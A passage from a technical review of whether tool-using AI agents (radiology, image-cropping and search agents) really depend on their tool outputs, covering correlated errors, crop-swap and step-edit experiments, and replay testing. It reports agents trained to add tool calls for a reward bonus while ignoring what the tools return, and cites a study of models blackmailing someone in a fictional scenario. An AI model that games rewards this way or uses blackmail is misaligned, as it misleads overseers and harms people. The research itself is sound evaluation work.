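Agreement between tools isn't always strong evidence that a result is correct. In the EviAgent log, three entries mention edema. The classifier identified it, the locating tool marked it in both lungs, and the retrieval tool found old reports about it. But the agent had asked the locating tool where the edema was, not whether there was any. The retrieval tool searches a separate collection of reports for each suspected condition, so it would return reports about edema whether or not the patient had it. The second and third entries are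 therefore very weak confirmation of the first.

### Why agreement can be weak evidence

Tools can make the same mistake even when they examine a scan separately. If two classifiers were trained on reports from a hospital where radiologists often left out small effusions, both classifiers may miss small effusions.

Suppose each of two tools wrongly reports fluid in a fraction *p* of the scans that have none, and their errors have a correlation of ρ. The probability that both are wrong about such a scan is

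P(both wrong) = *p*² + ρ*p*(1 − *p*)

Suppose two tools are each wrong 10 percent of the time. If their errors are independent, both are wrong 1 percent of the time. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, this rises to 5.5 percent. If the second tool is effectively a copy of the first, the correlation is 1 and both are wrong 10 percent of the time, so the second tool adds nothing. Roschewitz and colleagues tell RadAgent to follow the majority of its tools, so the size of this correlation matters.

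Researchers have mostly measured such correlations in language models. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had models judge which of two responses was better. They converted the average correlation between errors, ρ̄, into an equivalent number of independent judges:

*n*_eff = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ̄)

Ten judges built from five open models had an average correlation of 0.21, so they provided about as much information as 3.5 independent judges. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91 to 93 percent of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. Although they came from different companies, the three were equivalent to only about 1.4 independent judges. These equivalents don't predict how accurate a majority vote will be.

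Errors can overlap much more when two models share a base model. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60 percent of the time on average, against 33 percent by chance. The figure was 97 percent for two closely related Llama models, which the researchers attribute to one being a vision model based on the other's text-only family. RadAgent's classifier and CT-Chat share CT-CLIP, so their errors may overlap in the same way.

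Adding more models doesn't necessarily fix this. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3 percent of the time, compared with 90.5 percent for the best single model. At least one model had the right answer to 98.4 percent of the questions, so the vote failed to select an available right answer on about 14 percent of them.

There is less evidence about medical imaging tools. *Medical foundation models converge less under label supervision* (2026) compared how 18 models represent chest X-rays. Models with representations closer to the others' were not significantly more accurate. With only 18 models, the study could easily have missed a moderate relationship, and similar representations don't always lead to the same findings.

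Tools that fail on different scans can still be useful together. In *Mind the Tool Failures*, Gan, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained an agent to combine several chest X-ray classifiers. They rewarded it for accurate probabilities, added 0.1 when it was right and most of its tools were wrong, and subtracted 0.1 when it was wrong and most of them were right. They report average gains of 7.5 percent in accuracy and 6.8 percent in F1. *Which Tool Response Should I Trust?* (2026) similarly teaches a chest X-ray agent which tool to trust for each type of question.

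This kind of training needs images with known answers, so someone still has to check the tools, but they can do it before the agent is put into use. The training may also make individual traces harder to interpret. An agent might reject two tools' results because it learned during training that those tools often miss small effusions. The trace would show two results against the finding and one in favour, but the agent's reason for accepting the one in favour might exist only in its weights.

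## Whether the agent uses what its tools return

Many of the agents in the previous section made mistakes because they relied too heavily on a tool. Other agents get good results from their tools but give the same answers they would have given without them.

This failure is easiest to study in agents that answer questions about photographs by cropping and enlarging parts of them. The tool output is a picture, so anyone can check whether it shows the right thing. The whole photograph stays in the agent's input, so the agent can also answer from that. Most of the experiments below use VStar, a set of multiple-choice questions about small objects in high-resolution photographs, such as what colour a cart is.

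### Whether the crop shows the right object

Hou and colleagues gave GPT-4o the question and one image crop at a time, without the agent's reasoning, and asked whether the crop clearly showed anything the question mentioned. An answer passed if at least one of its crops did. For the agent DeepEyes, 57 percent of correct answers passed, and for the agent Pixel-Reasoner, 43 percent did.

The test is easy to pass. For a question about where a dog is relative to a bicycle, a crop showing only the dog passes. The judge may also make mistakes. When Zhao and colleagues compared a different language model with human annotators on the same kind of decision, the two agreed only moderately (a kappa of 0.44, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). A crop often shows only part of an object, and the annotators sometimes disagreed with each other.

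Hou and colleagues' own agent, CodeV, crops by writing short Python programs. Its training reward was

*R* = λ(acc) *r*(acc) + λ(tool) *r*(tool)

Here *r*(acc) measures whether the final answer is right, and *r*(tool) is the average score of the tool calls. A second model, Qwen2.5-VL-32B, scores each call by whether its output offers useful evidence for the question. It doesn't receive CodeV's code or written thoughts, which the researchers had found expensive and unreliable to judge. A huge crop in which the object is barely visible scores low, and a pointless call, such as opening the image and saving it again, scores below zero. The researchers kept λ(tool) smaller than λ(acc), so a correct answer mattered most.

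CodeV gave a correct answer with at least one relevant crop on 68.0 percent of all VStar questions, compared with 49.7 percent for DeepEyes and 34.1 percent for Pixel-Reasoner. CodeV and DeepEyes were equally accurate, at 84.8 percent, so the reward improved the crops without improving the answers. On HR-Bench 8K, a benchmark with larger images, CodeV got 71.3 percent of questions right but had a relevant crop for only 13.3 percent.

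Some of the improvement may come from extra attempts. Zhao and colleagues' annotators looked at a small sample of first crops and found the object in 67.5 percent of CodeV's and 66.3 percent of DeepEyes's. CodeV often crops again, and each new crop is another chance to pass.

The reward depends only on the crop and the final answer, so an agent could earn the full reward by cropping the right place, ignoring the cropped image, and answering correctly from the whole photograph.

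### Swapping the crop

Zhao and colleagues tested whether agents read their crops correctly. They ran each agent up to its first tool call, then replaced the returned crop with either a crop centred on the object or a random crop without it. They used a language model to classify whether the agent's next output described the object as visible.

| Agent | Said a visible object was absent (%) | Said an absent object was visible (%) | Right overall (%) |
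|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 1.6 | 98.8 | 50.0 |
| Pixel-Reasoner | 2.3 | 56.9 | 70.8 |
| CodeV | 87.9 | 0.7 | 55.2 |
| FaithTwI | 8.7 | 2.2 | 94.5 |

FaithTwI is the researchers' own agent, described later in this section. An agent that always wrote "I can see it" would be right half the time, and DeepEyes wrote this almost every time. It reported seeing the object in 98 percent of plain black images. Human annotators agreed with the judge on 95.6 percent of the swapped images they checked, so the judge's mistakes are unlikely to explain these results.

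CodeV can pass the first test and fail this one because the first test checks only whether the tool returns a crop of the right object. After reporting that the object is absent, CodeV tends to crop again, which in a trace looks like careful checking. But it does this after both good and bad crops, so the retry isn't evidence that it detected a problem.

DeepEyes's failure is harder to spot in a single trace. When its crop is good, the log contains the right picture followed by a correct description. A reader would have to find a run with a bad crop to discover that DeepEyes describes the object whether or not the crop is good.

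DeepEyes often chose its answer before calling the tool. Asked about the cart, it wrote that the cart was green and that the correct option was D, then called the tool. It gave or implied an answer before the first crop on 88.0 percent of questions, and its final answer was the same in 95.2 percent of those cases. Anyone with the trace can check whether an answer appears before the first tool call. However, the absence of an early answer does little to show that a model used its crops correctly. Pixel-Reasoner gave an early answer on only 21.8 percent of questions and CodeV on 8.2 percent, but both still misread their crops.

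### Whether the answer changes

Misreading the first crop doesn't always affect the final answer, so researchers have also tested directly whether the crops affect that answer. *The Illusion of Visual Tool-Use* reports an experiment on VStar in which every crop in a run came from a random part of the photograph instead of the part the agent had requested.

| Agent | Accuracy with real crops (%) | Accuracy with random crops (%) | Runs with random crops that reached the call limit (%) |
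|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 83.3 | 83.8 | 0 |
| Thyme | 83.2 | 82.2 | 0 |
| Pixel-Reasoner | 84.8 | 82.7 | 0 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 86.4 | 38.2 | 50.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 91.1 | 30.4 | 59.2 |
| Mini-o3 | 87.8 | 23.6 | 84.8 |

The first three agents did about as well with random pictures as with the crops they requested, though Pixel-Reasoner lost 15.1 points on a different benchmark. The other three lost most of their accuracy. They often wrote that the crop didn't match their request, then kept cropping until they ran out of calls. Making them answer at the limit recovered some of the lost accuracy, but they remained well below normal. Ignoring crops is a problem with particular agents, and a developer can test for it without access to the model's internals.

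Hou and colleagues did a similar experiment with CodeV. Random crops changed its written reasoning in 82.7 percent of cases and its next actions in 44.5 percent, but its answer in only 8.9 percent. They conclude that CodeV relies on its tool outputs. That conclusion is fair for the reasoning and the actions, but the answer rarely depended on the crops. CodeV often reasoned in text or answered directly instead.

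*The Illusion of Visual Tool-Use* also measures the contribution of single crops. Let *g* be the probability the model gives to the correct option minus the probability it gives to the strongest wrong one. The researchers compute *g* after the real crop and again after a random crop, with everything before it unchanged:

visual evidence gain = *g*(real crop) − *g*(random crop)

For DeepEyes, a call that returned the real crop raised *g* by 0.41 on average, and a call that returned a random crop raised it by 0.36. Only 0.05 of the increase came from what the crop showed, and the rest came from making the call. For Qwen3-VL-8B, the increases were 0.200 with the real crop and 0.001 with a random one, so nearly all of the increase came from what the crop showed.

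The researchers label a run "Calling Without Looking" if the model was already almost certain before its first call (*g* above 0.95) or if no crop raised *g* by at least 0.01 more than a random crop did. The label applied to 72.8 percent of DeepEyes's runs, 70.7 percent of Qwen3-VL-8B's and 34.6 percent of Mini-o3's.

The label "Calling Without Looking" suits DeepEyes but is misleading for Qwen3-VL-8B. Random crops lowered that model's accuracy by 60.7 points, and only about 29 percent of its runs fell outside the labeled group. So on at least 31 of every 100 questions, a run with that label lost a correct answer when the crops were random. The model evidently used the crops, but a good crop couldn't make it much more confident than it already was.

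### How training produces unused calls

Reinforcement learning for these agents usually compares several attempts at the same question. Suppose an agent attempts the cart question twelve times. In six attempts it reads the colour from the crop, and in the other six it ignores the crop and reads the colour from the whole photograph. If all twelve answers are right and the reward depends only on the answer, every attempt gets the same score, so the training doesn't favour reading the crop.

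Rewarding a model for using tools can make it more likely to ignore what they return. Wang, Xing and colleagues (2026) point out in *FaithEyes* that DeepEyes's training gave a bonus whenever a correct answer came with a tool call, whether or not the cropped image it returned was useful. The easiest way to earn the bonus is to answer from the whole photograph and add a call.

Zhao and colleagues repeated DeepEyes's training and tested the agent as it trained. Its accuracy on VStar without tools rose from 71.9 to 83.3 percent. Over the same period, the rate at which it reported seeing the object in crops that didn't contain it rose from 51.7 to 100 percent. The agent was learning to answer without using the crop, though it still requested one almost every time.

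The finished agents gained little from their tools. Access to tools changed their accuracy by between −2.0 and +3.0 points across VStar and two sizes of HR-Bench. Zhao and colleagues write that all three agents called tools on over 94 percent of questions, but in their detailed results only DeepEyes and CodeV did. Pixel-Reasoner called them on 41 to 76 percent.

Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?*, found a similar pattern in two models that they trained to crop. At regular points in training, they tested each model with and without the tool and split the difference in accuracy into gains and harms:

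accuracy with tool − accuracy without = gains − harms

Most of the models' improvement during training also appeared without the tool. The tool's own contribution depends on gains, which are questions the model gets right only with the tool, and harms, which are questions it gets right only without it. That contribution improved mainly because harms became rarer, and the models made limited progress at using crops to correct their mistakes.

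Guo, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *With Tools or Because of Tools?*, studied DeepEyesV2 and Thyme, two finished agents that process images with code. In one run, an agent was asked what a glove was made of and wrote a program that only reloaded and displayed the original photograph. Of the problems that DeepEyesV2 solved with tools, 93.2 percent were also solved without them, either by the same agent when told not to use tools or by a separate model that had never learned to use them. For Thyme, the share was 96.0 percent. These numbers are somewhat inflated because a problem counts if either alternative solves it. They also don't show that the tool contributed nothing in a given run, since an agent can rely on a cropped image to answer a question it could have answered another way.

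When DeepEyesV2 called a tool, about as many of its answers went from right to wrong (9.4 percent) as from wrong to right (9.3 percent), compared with its tool-free run. Guo and colleagues also edited finished runs, keeping either the tool call or its result and removing the other. DeepEyesV2 stayed closer to its normal pattern of right and wrong answers when they kept the call. For Thyme, keeping the result preserved the pattern slightly better.

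*The Illusion of Visual Tool-Use* presents the reward explanation as a hypothesis, because confirming it would require training agents that differ only in their reward. *FaithEyes* comes close to doing this.

### Judging each crop during the run

FaithEyes is an agent that judges its own image crops. After each call, the same model receives the crop and the question under a separate prompt, decides whether the crop helps, and gives a reason. The verdict goes into the agent's context. If it is negative, the crop stays out, which saves computation and pushes the agent to try again or use the original image.

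The verdicts also determine the tool reward:

*r*(tool) = 1 − (failed calls + unhelpful calls) / all calls

An agent that makes four tool calls, one of which crashes and one of which misses the object, earns a reward of 0.5 even if its answer is wrong. When only correct answers earned a reward, up to 18 percent of the agent's code failed to run, and the agent eventually stopped using tools.

Wang and colleagues measured the share of correct runs with crops that included at least one helpful crop. Removing the reward scaling reduced this share from 86.7 to 75.5 percent on VStar and from 53.1 to 9.8 percent on HR-Bench 8K. This is good evidence that the reward affects where an agent crops, particularly in large images. Leaving the verdicts out of the context also reduced the HR-Bench 8K share, to 15.7 percent.

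However, this is the first kind of test, so it doesn't show whether FaithEyes reads a good crop correctly. The evaluation also used a judge of the same model family and size as the model that wrote the explanations for FaithEyes's training verdicts, so the agent may have learned that judge's preferences. The harness should save discarded crops as well as what entered the context, so that a reader can check the verdicts on them.

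### Training on questions where the crop helps

Zhao and colleagues changed the questions instead of scoring the crops. If an agent can answer most of its training questions from the whole photograph, they reasoned, it has no need to read the crop. They therefore trained FaithTwI on questions for which a good crop helps the current version of the agent:

accuracy(photograph + good crop) − accuracy(photograph alone) ≥ δ

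For instance, if the agent answers correctly in four of ten attempts from the photograph alone and in nine of ten with a good crop, the difference is 0.5. The researchers keep the question if this difference is at least δ, the minimum improvement. They repeated this check throughout training, because a question that needs a crop early on may not need one later. Only 22.6 percent of the questions they checked passed.

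The questions were generated by finding objects of at most 64 by 64 pixels in large photographs and asking about fine details. In some photographs the object was hidden so that the right response was to say the question had no answer. The agent also received a small reward for answering correctly without tools on questions it could already answer that way. Without this reward, an agent that always crops would rarely show what it could do unaided.

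In 94.5 percent of swapped crops, FaithTwI correctly identified whether the object was visible. Annotators found that when its first crop showed the wrong region, it detected the error and cropped again 92.4 percent of the time, whereas DeepEyes continued as if the object were there in 90.9 percent of such cases. FaithTwI also gained more from its tools, scoring 77.3 percent on HR-Bench 8K with them and 71.5 percent without.

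An earlier training stage with 1,000 worked examples did more to help it recognise crops than the selection of questions did. Recognition fell to 51.9 percent when the researchers left out that stage, but only to 91.9 percent when they left out the selection and the extra reward instead. The version trained without the worked examples reported seeing the object in 96.3 percent of crops that didn't contain it, almost as often as DeepEyes.

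In the worked examples, an agent describes each crop and then states whether the object is visible, which is what the test measures. According to the paper's abstract, faithfulness can come from the right training data "without directly supervising the reasoning process", but these examples do supervise it. The ablation also makes it less likely that unsuitable questions cause the problem, since an agent trained on suitable ones still misread its crops. The selection and the extra reward did raise accuracy, by a combined 5.4 points on HR-Bench 8K.

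The swapped-crop score also covers only what the agent writes immediately after its first crop. An agent could describe every crop correctly and still base its final answer on the whole photograph. The gap between FaithTwI's accuracy with and without tools suggests that the agent often uses the crops, but doesn't show in which runs.

### Search agents that answer from memory

A search agent isn't given the answer in its input, but it may remember it from training. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) tested how much this matters on BrowseComp, a benchmark of questions meant to require long web searches. Without tools, the best of six models answered 44.5 percent of the questions correctly in at least one of four attempts. *REDSearcher* (2026) also reports that several strong search agents keep some of their accuracy without tools, and recommends looking at the improvement from tools as well as the final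 score.

The agents also tended to base their searches on their own guesses. More than half of their queries used information that had first appeared in the model's reasoning and not in a search result. This isn't necessarily a fault, since people also search by guessing and checking. More worryingly, when a search returned a document supporting the answer, the evidence appeared in the agent's reasoning or answer within the next three rounds less than a third of the time. That figure probably understates how often agents used the evidence, because an agent can use a document later or without mentioning it.

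*LiveBrowseComp* then removed every supporting document from the collection that the agents searched. Average accuracy fell from 26.1 percent with no search tool to 6.2 percent with a search tool that couldn't find the evidence. Agents answering only from memory should have scored about the same in both cases. The paper treats the drop as a sign that agents use search to confirm what they already believe. The drop also shows that the search results had a large effect on their answers. DeepEyes kept its answer whatever the tool returned, but these agents abandoned correct answers when they couldn't confirm them, or followed misleading documents, as agents did in the previous section.

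*Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents* (2026) gives more reason to think that retrieved pages matter. It compared agents on 366 questions for which only some retrieved the key evidence. Those agents were right 73.8 percent of the time, and the others 2.2 percent. An agent that remembers the answer can search for it by name, retrieve the page easily, and count as having found the evidence, which could explain the apparent conflict with the 44.5 percent above. The comparison therefore shows that agents rarely succeed without the page, but it doesn't show how many knew the answer before they found it.

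An early guess matters less to a reader of the trace here than it does with DeepEyes. If the agent guesses a name and then opens a page that confirms it, the reader can check that page, which supports the answer even if the answer didn't depend on it. The danger is an answer whose log includes a relevant page that the agent never opened.

*Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026) examines runs in which an agent adopted a wrong answer that the researchers had put in the prompt as a hint. In eight of ten such runs by Qwen3.5, the search results included the page with the right answer, but the agent opened it in only three. Another model, Nemotron, never retrieved the page in its 21 such runs. These numbers are small, and an agent can also see evidence in a search preview without opening the page. But the harness log separates the pages a search listed from the pages the agent opened,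 so a reader can tell whether the search missed the right page or the agent didn't open it.

Developers can also keep agents from answering from memory by asking about recent events. The LiveBrowseComp benchmark contains 335 questions that each depend on a little-known fact from the 90 days before the benchmark was built. Without tools, every model scored below 2 percent. With tools, eleven models scored between 28.0 and 43.2 percent, compared with 51.4 to 77.3 percent on BrowseComp. People solved about the same share of both sets (31 and 30 percent), so the new questions don't seem to be harder to research. A correct answer almost certainly relied on something the agent found during the run, though the score doesn't show which page it came from.

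## Testing dependence by editing a recorded step

Replacing an agent's image crops with random ones can show that an answer doesn't depend on a crop. But a random crop rarely implies a particular new answer, so researchers usually can't check whether the agent responded to it correctly. Some tasks allow a stricter test because a fixed rule determines the correct answer for any version of the step.

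### Why agreement is weak evidence

Suppose a model reads an input *X*, writes an intermediate step *M* and then gives a decision *Y*. The decision may depend on the step (*X* → *M* → *Y*). But the input is still in the prompt, so the model can also decide from it directly (*X* → *Y*). Both routes use the same input, so they usually lead to the same decision.

If the agent in the effusion example could see the scan as well as its tool outputs, it could write "right" because the segmentation program marked fluid on that side or because it saw the fluid in the scan itself. The log would look the same in both cases, so collecting more logs like it wouldn't show which source the agent used.

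To test whether the agent's report depends on the marked region, someone can move the region to the left and leave the scan unchanged. The region then implies "left", while the scan still implies "right". If the agent writes "left", its report depends on the region. If it writes "right", it had another way to reach that answer, though it may still have used the region in the original run.

### Edits with one correct response

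Somov and colleagues built their test around tasks in which a fixed function *C* computes the decision from the step. They used four datasets:

- RiceChem contains students' answers to chemistry questions. The model fills in a checklist of true-or-false items, and the grade is the number of items marked true.
- AVeriTeC is the fact-checking task from the first section, in which the answers to yes-or-no sub-questions determine the verdict.
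- TabFact contains statements about tables. The model writes a database-style query, and running the query gives true or false.
- CRUXEval contains short Python functions. The model writes down the value of each variable line by line, then gives the function's result.

The model first produces a step and a decision. If the step is wrong, the researchers replace it with the right one (a *correction*). If the step is right, they introduce an error (a *counterfactual* edit). They then give the model the original input again, without its earlier decision, and begin its response with the edited step, so the model fills in only the decision.

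Write *m*ᵢ for the model's own step on case *i* and *y*ᵢ for its decision. Write *m*ᵢ\* for the edited step and *y*ᵢ\* for the decision after the edit. The expression **1**[…] equals 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 if it doesn't. The two main scores are

*F*(ID) = (1/*N*) Σ **1**[*C*(*m*ᵢ) = *y*ᵢ]

*F*(Strong) = (1/*N*) Σ **1**[*C*(*m*ᵢ) = *y*ᵢ and *C*(*m*ᵢ\*) = *y*ᵢ\*]

*F*(ID) is the share of cases in which the model's decision agrees with its own step. ("ID" stands for "in-distribution", meaning that nobody has edited anything.) *F*(Strong) also requires the new decision to follow the edited step. The gap between them is

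Δ = *F*(ID) − *F*(Strong)

This is the share of cases in which the model agreed with its own step but didn't follow the edit. Somov and colleagues call both scores faithfulness, but neither measures accuracy, and only *F*(Strong) tests dependence.

### Grading three students

Two of the paper's examples show how the scores work. Both use the question of why removing each successive electron from silicon takes more energy, and Qwen-3 8B graded the answers with an eight-item checklist.

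For one student, the model marked seven checklist items true and gave a grade of 7. When the researchers changed one of the seven to false, the model gave a 6. The grade matched the checklist both before and after the edit, so the case counts towards both scores.

For another student, the model marked four checklist items true but gave a grade of 6. (The paper describes this checklist as supporting a 6, but the printed version has only four true items.) The researchers then substituted the correct checklist, which had two true items, and the model gave a 2. The model followed the edit, but the case counts towards neither score because the original grade didn't match the original checklist.

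For a third, invented student, the model marks five items true and gives a 5. Someone changes one item to false, and the model still gives a 5. Over the three students, *F*(ID) is 2/3, *F*(Strong) is 1/3 and the gap is 1/3. The gap comes entirely from the third student, the only one for whom the agreement between checklist and grade was misleading.

### Results for twelve models

The researchers tested twelve open models, ranging from 1.7 billion to 235 billion parameters. The table gives averages over all twelve, calculated from the paper's results for each model.

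| Dataset | Agreed with own step, *F*(ID) | Followed the edited step | Did both, *F*(Strong) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RiceChem | 0.63 | 0.58 | 0.46 | 0.18 |
| AVeriTeC | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.24 |
| TabFact | 0.29 | 0.48 | 0.22 | 0.07 |
| CRUXEval | 0.46 | 0.30 | 0.23 | 0.24 |

The small gap on TabFact is misleading. Models agreed with their own queries on only 29 percent of the statements, so there were few cases in which an edit could produce a gap. In those cases, they failed to follow the edit about a quarter of the time, a rate similar to that on RiceChem. On CRUXEval, they failed about half the time.

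Qwen3-235B had the largest gap. On CRUXEval, its result agreed with its own trace 74 percent of the time, but it both agreed and followed the edit only 16 percent of the time. One of the paper's examples suggests why. A function adds 1 to *x*, stores the result as *y* and returns *y* × 2. For *x* = 3, the correct trace has *y* = 4 and the result is 8. The researchers change the trace to *y* = 7, which implies a result of 14. But the code is still in the prompt, so a model that is good at reading code can compute *y* = 4 from it and answer 8.

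This probably explains why the gap on CRUXEval tended to grow with model size in the Qwen family, from 0.13 in the smallest model to 0.58 in the largest. On RiceChem, where a grade is hard to guess without adding up the checklist, the largest models had some of the smallest gaps. A developer therefore can't assume that a more capable model will rely more on its recorded steps, because it may need them less.

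Most models changed their answer to match an introduced error more often than to match a correction, especially on RiceChem and TabFact. A doctor who corrects one of an agent's steps may therefore not correct its conclusion. Some of the difference may come from the choice of cases, since the researchers could only correct steps that the model had got wrong, and those inputs were probably harder. When a correction failed, the model must have misread the input again or failed to apply the rule. A conflict with the input can't explain the failure, because a corrected step agrees with the input.

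Some low scores may have nothing to do with dependence. The researchers extracted answers by matching text patterns, so an answer in the wrong format counts as a failure. Llama-3.2 3B scored zero on every TabFact measure, probably because it couldn't write queries in the required format, and those zeros give it a perfect gap of zero.

The results may not carry over to the models that power current agents. The test needs control over the start of the model's response, which most closed models don't allow. The researchers also switched off the reasoning mode of the Qwen 3 models, so these models couldn't work through the rule before answering. With reasoning on, a model might count the checklist items more reliably, or it might detect that the edited step conflicts with the input and override it.

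### Moving the rule into a tool

Somov and colleagues then used a program, rather than the model, to apply the rule. The model still filled in the checklist, but instead of writing a grade, it wrote a tool call containing the list of true and false entries. The program counted the true entries, and its result became the answer. For the other datasets, the model passed its sub-answers, query or code trace to a similar tool.

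Most gaps fell below 0.03 in the eight models tested this way. The exceptions included two small models on RiceChem, Gemma-2 2B (0.26) and Falcon-3 3B (0.18), which often failed to produce a correct call.

The size of the improvement on AVeriTeC is unclear because the paper gives conflicting starting gaps. Its main table lists 0.41 for Qwen-3 8B and 0.17 for Qwen-3 1.7B, while the text on the tool experiment gives 0.63 and 0.62. The final gaps were 0.03 or less in either case, so the conclusion still holds.

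The tool closes the gap almost by design, because the program computes the answer from the entries in the call. The model can no longer write an answer directly from the input, so the test measures only whether it copies the step into the call.

For the same reason, the experiment can't explain the original gap. Somov and colleagues attribute most of it to models struggling to compute the rule, but they conclude that the larger Qwen models bypassed the code trace and worked directly from the function. The tool removes both problems, so its success fits either explanation. Researchers could distinguish between them by showing the model an edited step without the original input. If the model follows the edit in that test but not when the input is present, it can apply the rule, and the input is probably why it failed.

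Average accuracy also fell on three of the four datasets when the answer was made to depend on the step: from 49 to 28 percent on TabFact, from 59 to 50 percent on AVeriTeC and from 40 to 30 percent on CRUXEval. It barely changed on RiceChem (28 to 29 percent). Malformed calls probably account for some of the loss. But a model that writes its own answer can also sometimes get it right despite a mistake in its step, and the tool prevents this.

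Developers can apply the same idea to an agent. In the effusion example, the harness could read the side from the marked region and insert "right" into the report itself. A doctor would then know where that word came from without running any experiment. The harness should pass the region directly to the code that writes the word, so that the model cannot miscopy it. For at least that one word, this restores the guarantee that visual programs had and free-running agents lost.

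The guarantee covers only the last link, from the step to the answer. If the program that loads the scan swaps left and right, the harness will insert the wrong side every time, and the model can't change it. The approach also works only for parts of the report that a rule can derive. A rule can compute a side or a volume from a region, but a rule for judging whether a finding suggests heart failure would be much harder to write.

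### Instructions and training

A model might ignore an edit because it treats the edit as a mistake. Somov and colleagues didn't mention in their standard prompts that anyone could change the step, so they tried two stronger versions. In the milder one, they told the model that someone might have altered the step and that the step should take priority over the input. In the other, they told the model to treat the step as the ultimate truth, even against common sense.

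The researchers describe the gains as limited and inconsistent, which is accurate for the two 8-billion-parameter models they focus on. With the strongest wording, the *F*(Strong) score of Qwen-3 8B rose from 0.52 to 0.63 on RiceChem but fell from 0.31 to 0.21 on AVeriTeC. The score of Llama-3.1 8B fell on RiceChem and rose on AVeriTeC.

Their full results look better for some larger models. On AVeriTeC, the strongest wording raised Qwen-3 32B's score from 0.50 to 0.76 and Llama-3.1 70B's from 0.59 to 0.75. With the same wording, Qwen-3 8B's score on code traces stayed at 0.30. The largest model, Qwen3-235B, fell to almost zero on AVeriTeC, but its accuracy also fell to zero. It had probably stopped giving answers in the expected format, since guessing between two verdicts would get about half right.

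The researchers also trained the two 8-billion-parameter models on pairs of responses to an edited step, one that followed the edit and one that kept the original decision. They used *direct preference optimization*, which makes a model more likely to produce the preferred response in each pair. Qwen-3 8B improved from 0.52 to 0.73 on RiceChem and from 0.30 to 0.37 on CRUXEval. Llama-3.1 8B improved from 0.22 to 0.34 on CRUXEval, though results differed greatly between training runs. It improved by at most 0.03 elsewhere.

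On AVeriTeC, training raised Qwen-3 8B's accuracy from 63 to 92 percent and its agreement with its own sub-answers from 0.72 to 0.93, but it did not make the model depend more on its steps. *F*(Strong) went from 0.31 to 0.29, so the gap between agreement and *F*(Strong) grew from 0.41 to 0.64. Someone who checked only whether the verdicts matched the recorded steps would have concluded that the training had worked.

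### Rerunning an agent with one step changed

Most agent tasks, such as writing a radiology report from three tool outputs, have no fixed rule like *C*. Developers can still edit a step and rerun the agent, but they have to choose in advance which part of the answer should change and account for changes that would have happened without the edit.

Those chance changes can be large. In *Same Patient, Different Order*, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) ran clinical agents five times on each task with identical inputs. At temperature 0.7, an 8-billion-parameter model placed orders in at least one run of 43 tasks, and its orders differed across the five runs in all 43. In 26 of them, it placed an order on some runs and none on others. The agents used small open models, and the rates were lower near temperature 0.

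But even at temperature 0, the share of programming tasks that Qwen3-32B solved ranged from 19.8 to 25.2 percent across ten evaluations on the same tasks in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026). Runs often diverged within the first few percent of their text, and these small differences grew into different approaches to the task.

Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, describe a good way to separate the effect of an edit from chance. They study agents that handle refunds, recalls and inventory for a simulated shop. They restore the shop to its exact state before a chosen step, replace the agent's action and let the same agent continue five times. Then they restore the same state again, replay the *original* action and let the agent continue another five times. The effect of the edit is

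effect = (1/*k*) Σ *Y*ⱼ(edited step) − (1/*k*) Σ *Y*ⱼ(original step)

Here *k* is 5, and *Y*ⱼ is 1 if run *j* completes the task and 0 if it doesn't.

Of 65 runs that had originally succeeded, 24 succeeded in fewer than four of five restarts without edits. Of 78 runs that had failed, 16 succeeded in two or more of these restarts, even though the researchers had excluded tasks that the agent didn't fail repeatedly. A developer who edited a step in one of those 16 runs and saw it succeed might have wrongly credited the edit.

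The same procedure works for tool outputs, with the outcome *Y* changed to suit the question. For the effusion example, it could go like this:

1. Choose the step and the words that should depend on it, such as the segmentation output and "right" in the report.
2. Restore the prompt and all stored tool results to their state just after the segmentation program ran.
3. Edit the output. Removing it tests whether the agent needs it at all. Replacing it with 120 millilitres on the left tests whether the report follows it, and gives a definite prediction. Corrupting it, for instance with an impossible volume, tests whether the agent notices.
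4. Let the agent finish several times with the edited output and equally often with the original.
5. Compare how often "right" appears in the two sets of reports.

Five runs of each kind are enough to detect only large effects. If the side changed in three of five edited runs and in none of the unedited ones, a split that uneven would still occur about one time in six if the edit had no effect. For a split of four against none, the figure is about one in twenty.

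Replacing a tool's result with an error message is a poor way to remove it, because the agent will probably notice the error and call the tool again. The replacement should be a result the tool could plausibly return. At temperature 0, unedited reruns may be nearly identical even though any small change to the prompt could change the rest of the run, so a harmless edit, such as rewording an output without changing its meaning, would be a useful extra comparison.

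Later tools can complicate the result. If the developer edits the segmentation output to place the fluid on the left, but the image model still runs on the real scan, its output will still place the fluid on the right. The edit then tests how the agent handles conflicting outputs. To test whether "right" depended on the tools at all, the developer would have to change the image model's output as well.

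Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, points out that rerunning an agent from an early step also redraws every later decision, so an irrelevant early step can seem to change the outcome. Comparing the edited reruns with unedited reruns from the same point controls for this, because the unedited reruns redraw the same later decisions.

Developers can edit tool outputs even when the model itself is closed, because the harness passes those outputs to the model. Editing the model's own reasoning is harder because it requires control over the model's text, and the model may treat a sentence it didn't write differently from one it did. In *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025), researchers inserted sentences expressing doubt or ethical concerns into the reasoning of models that were about to blackmail someone in a fictional scenario. Handwritten sentences had little effect on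 how often the models went on to blackmail. Sentences with the same meaning that the model itself had generated at that point had much larger effects, and some eliminated the blackmail entirely. A handwritten edit can therefore make reasoning look less influential than it is.

Models might also respond differently if they recognise that someone has edited their reasoning. In *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?*, Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested whether four open models could recognise such edits. When warned that an edit was possible, the models detected edits only slightly more often than chance, even when half of the reasoning was missing. Without a warning, they did no better than chance. The researchers couldn't test the leading closed models, which may be better at this. A model can also correct a statement that looks wrong without recognising that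 someone edited it.

### When removing a step changes nothing

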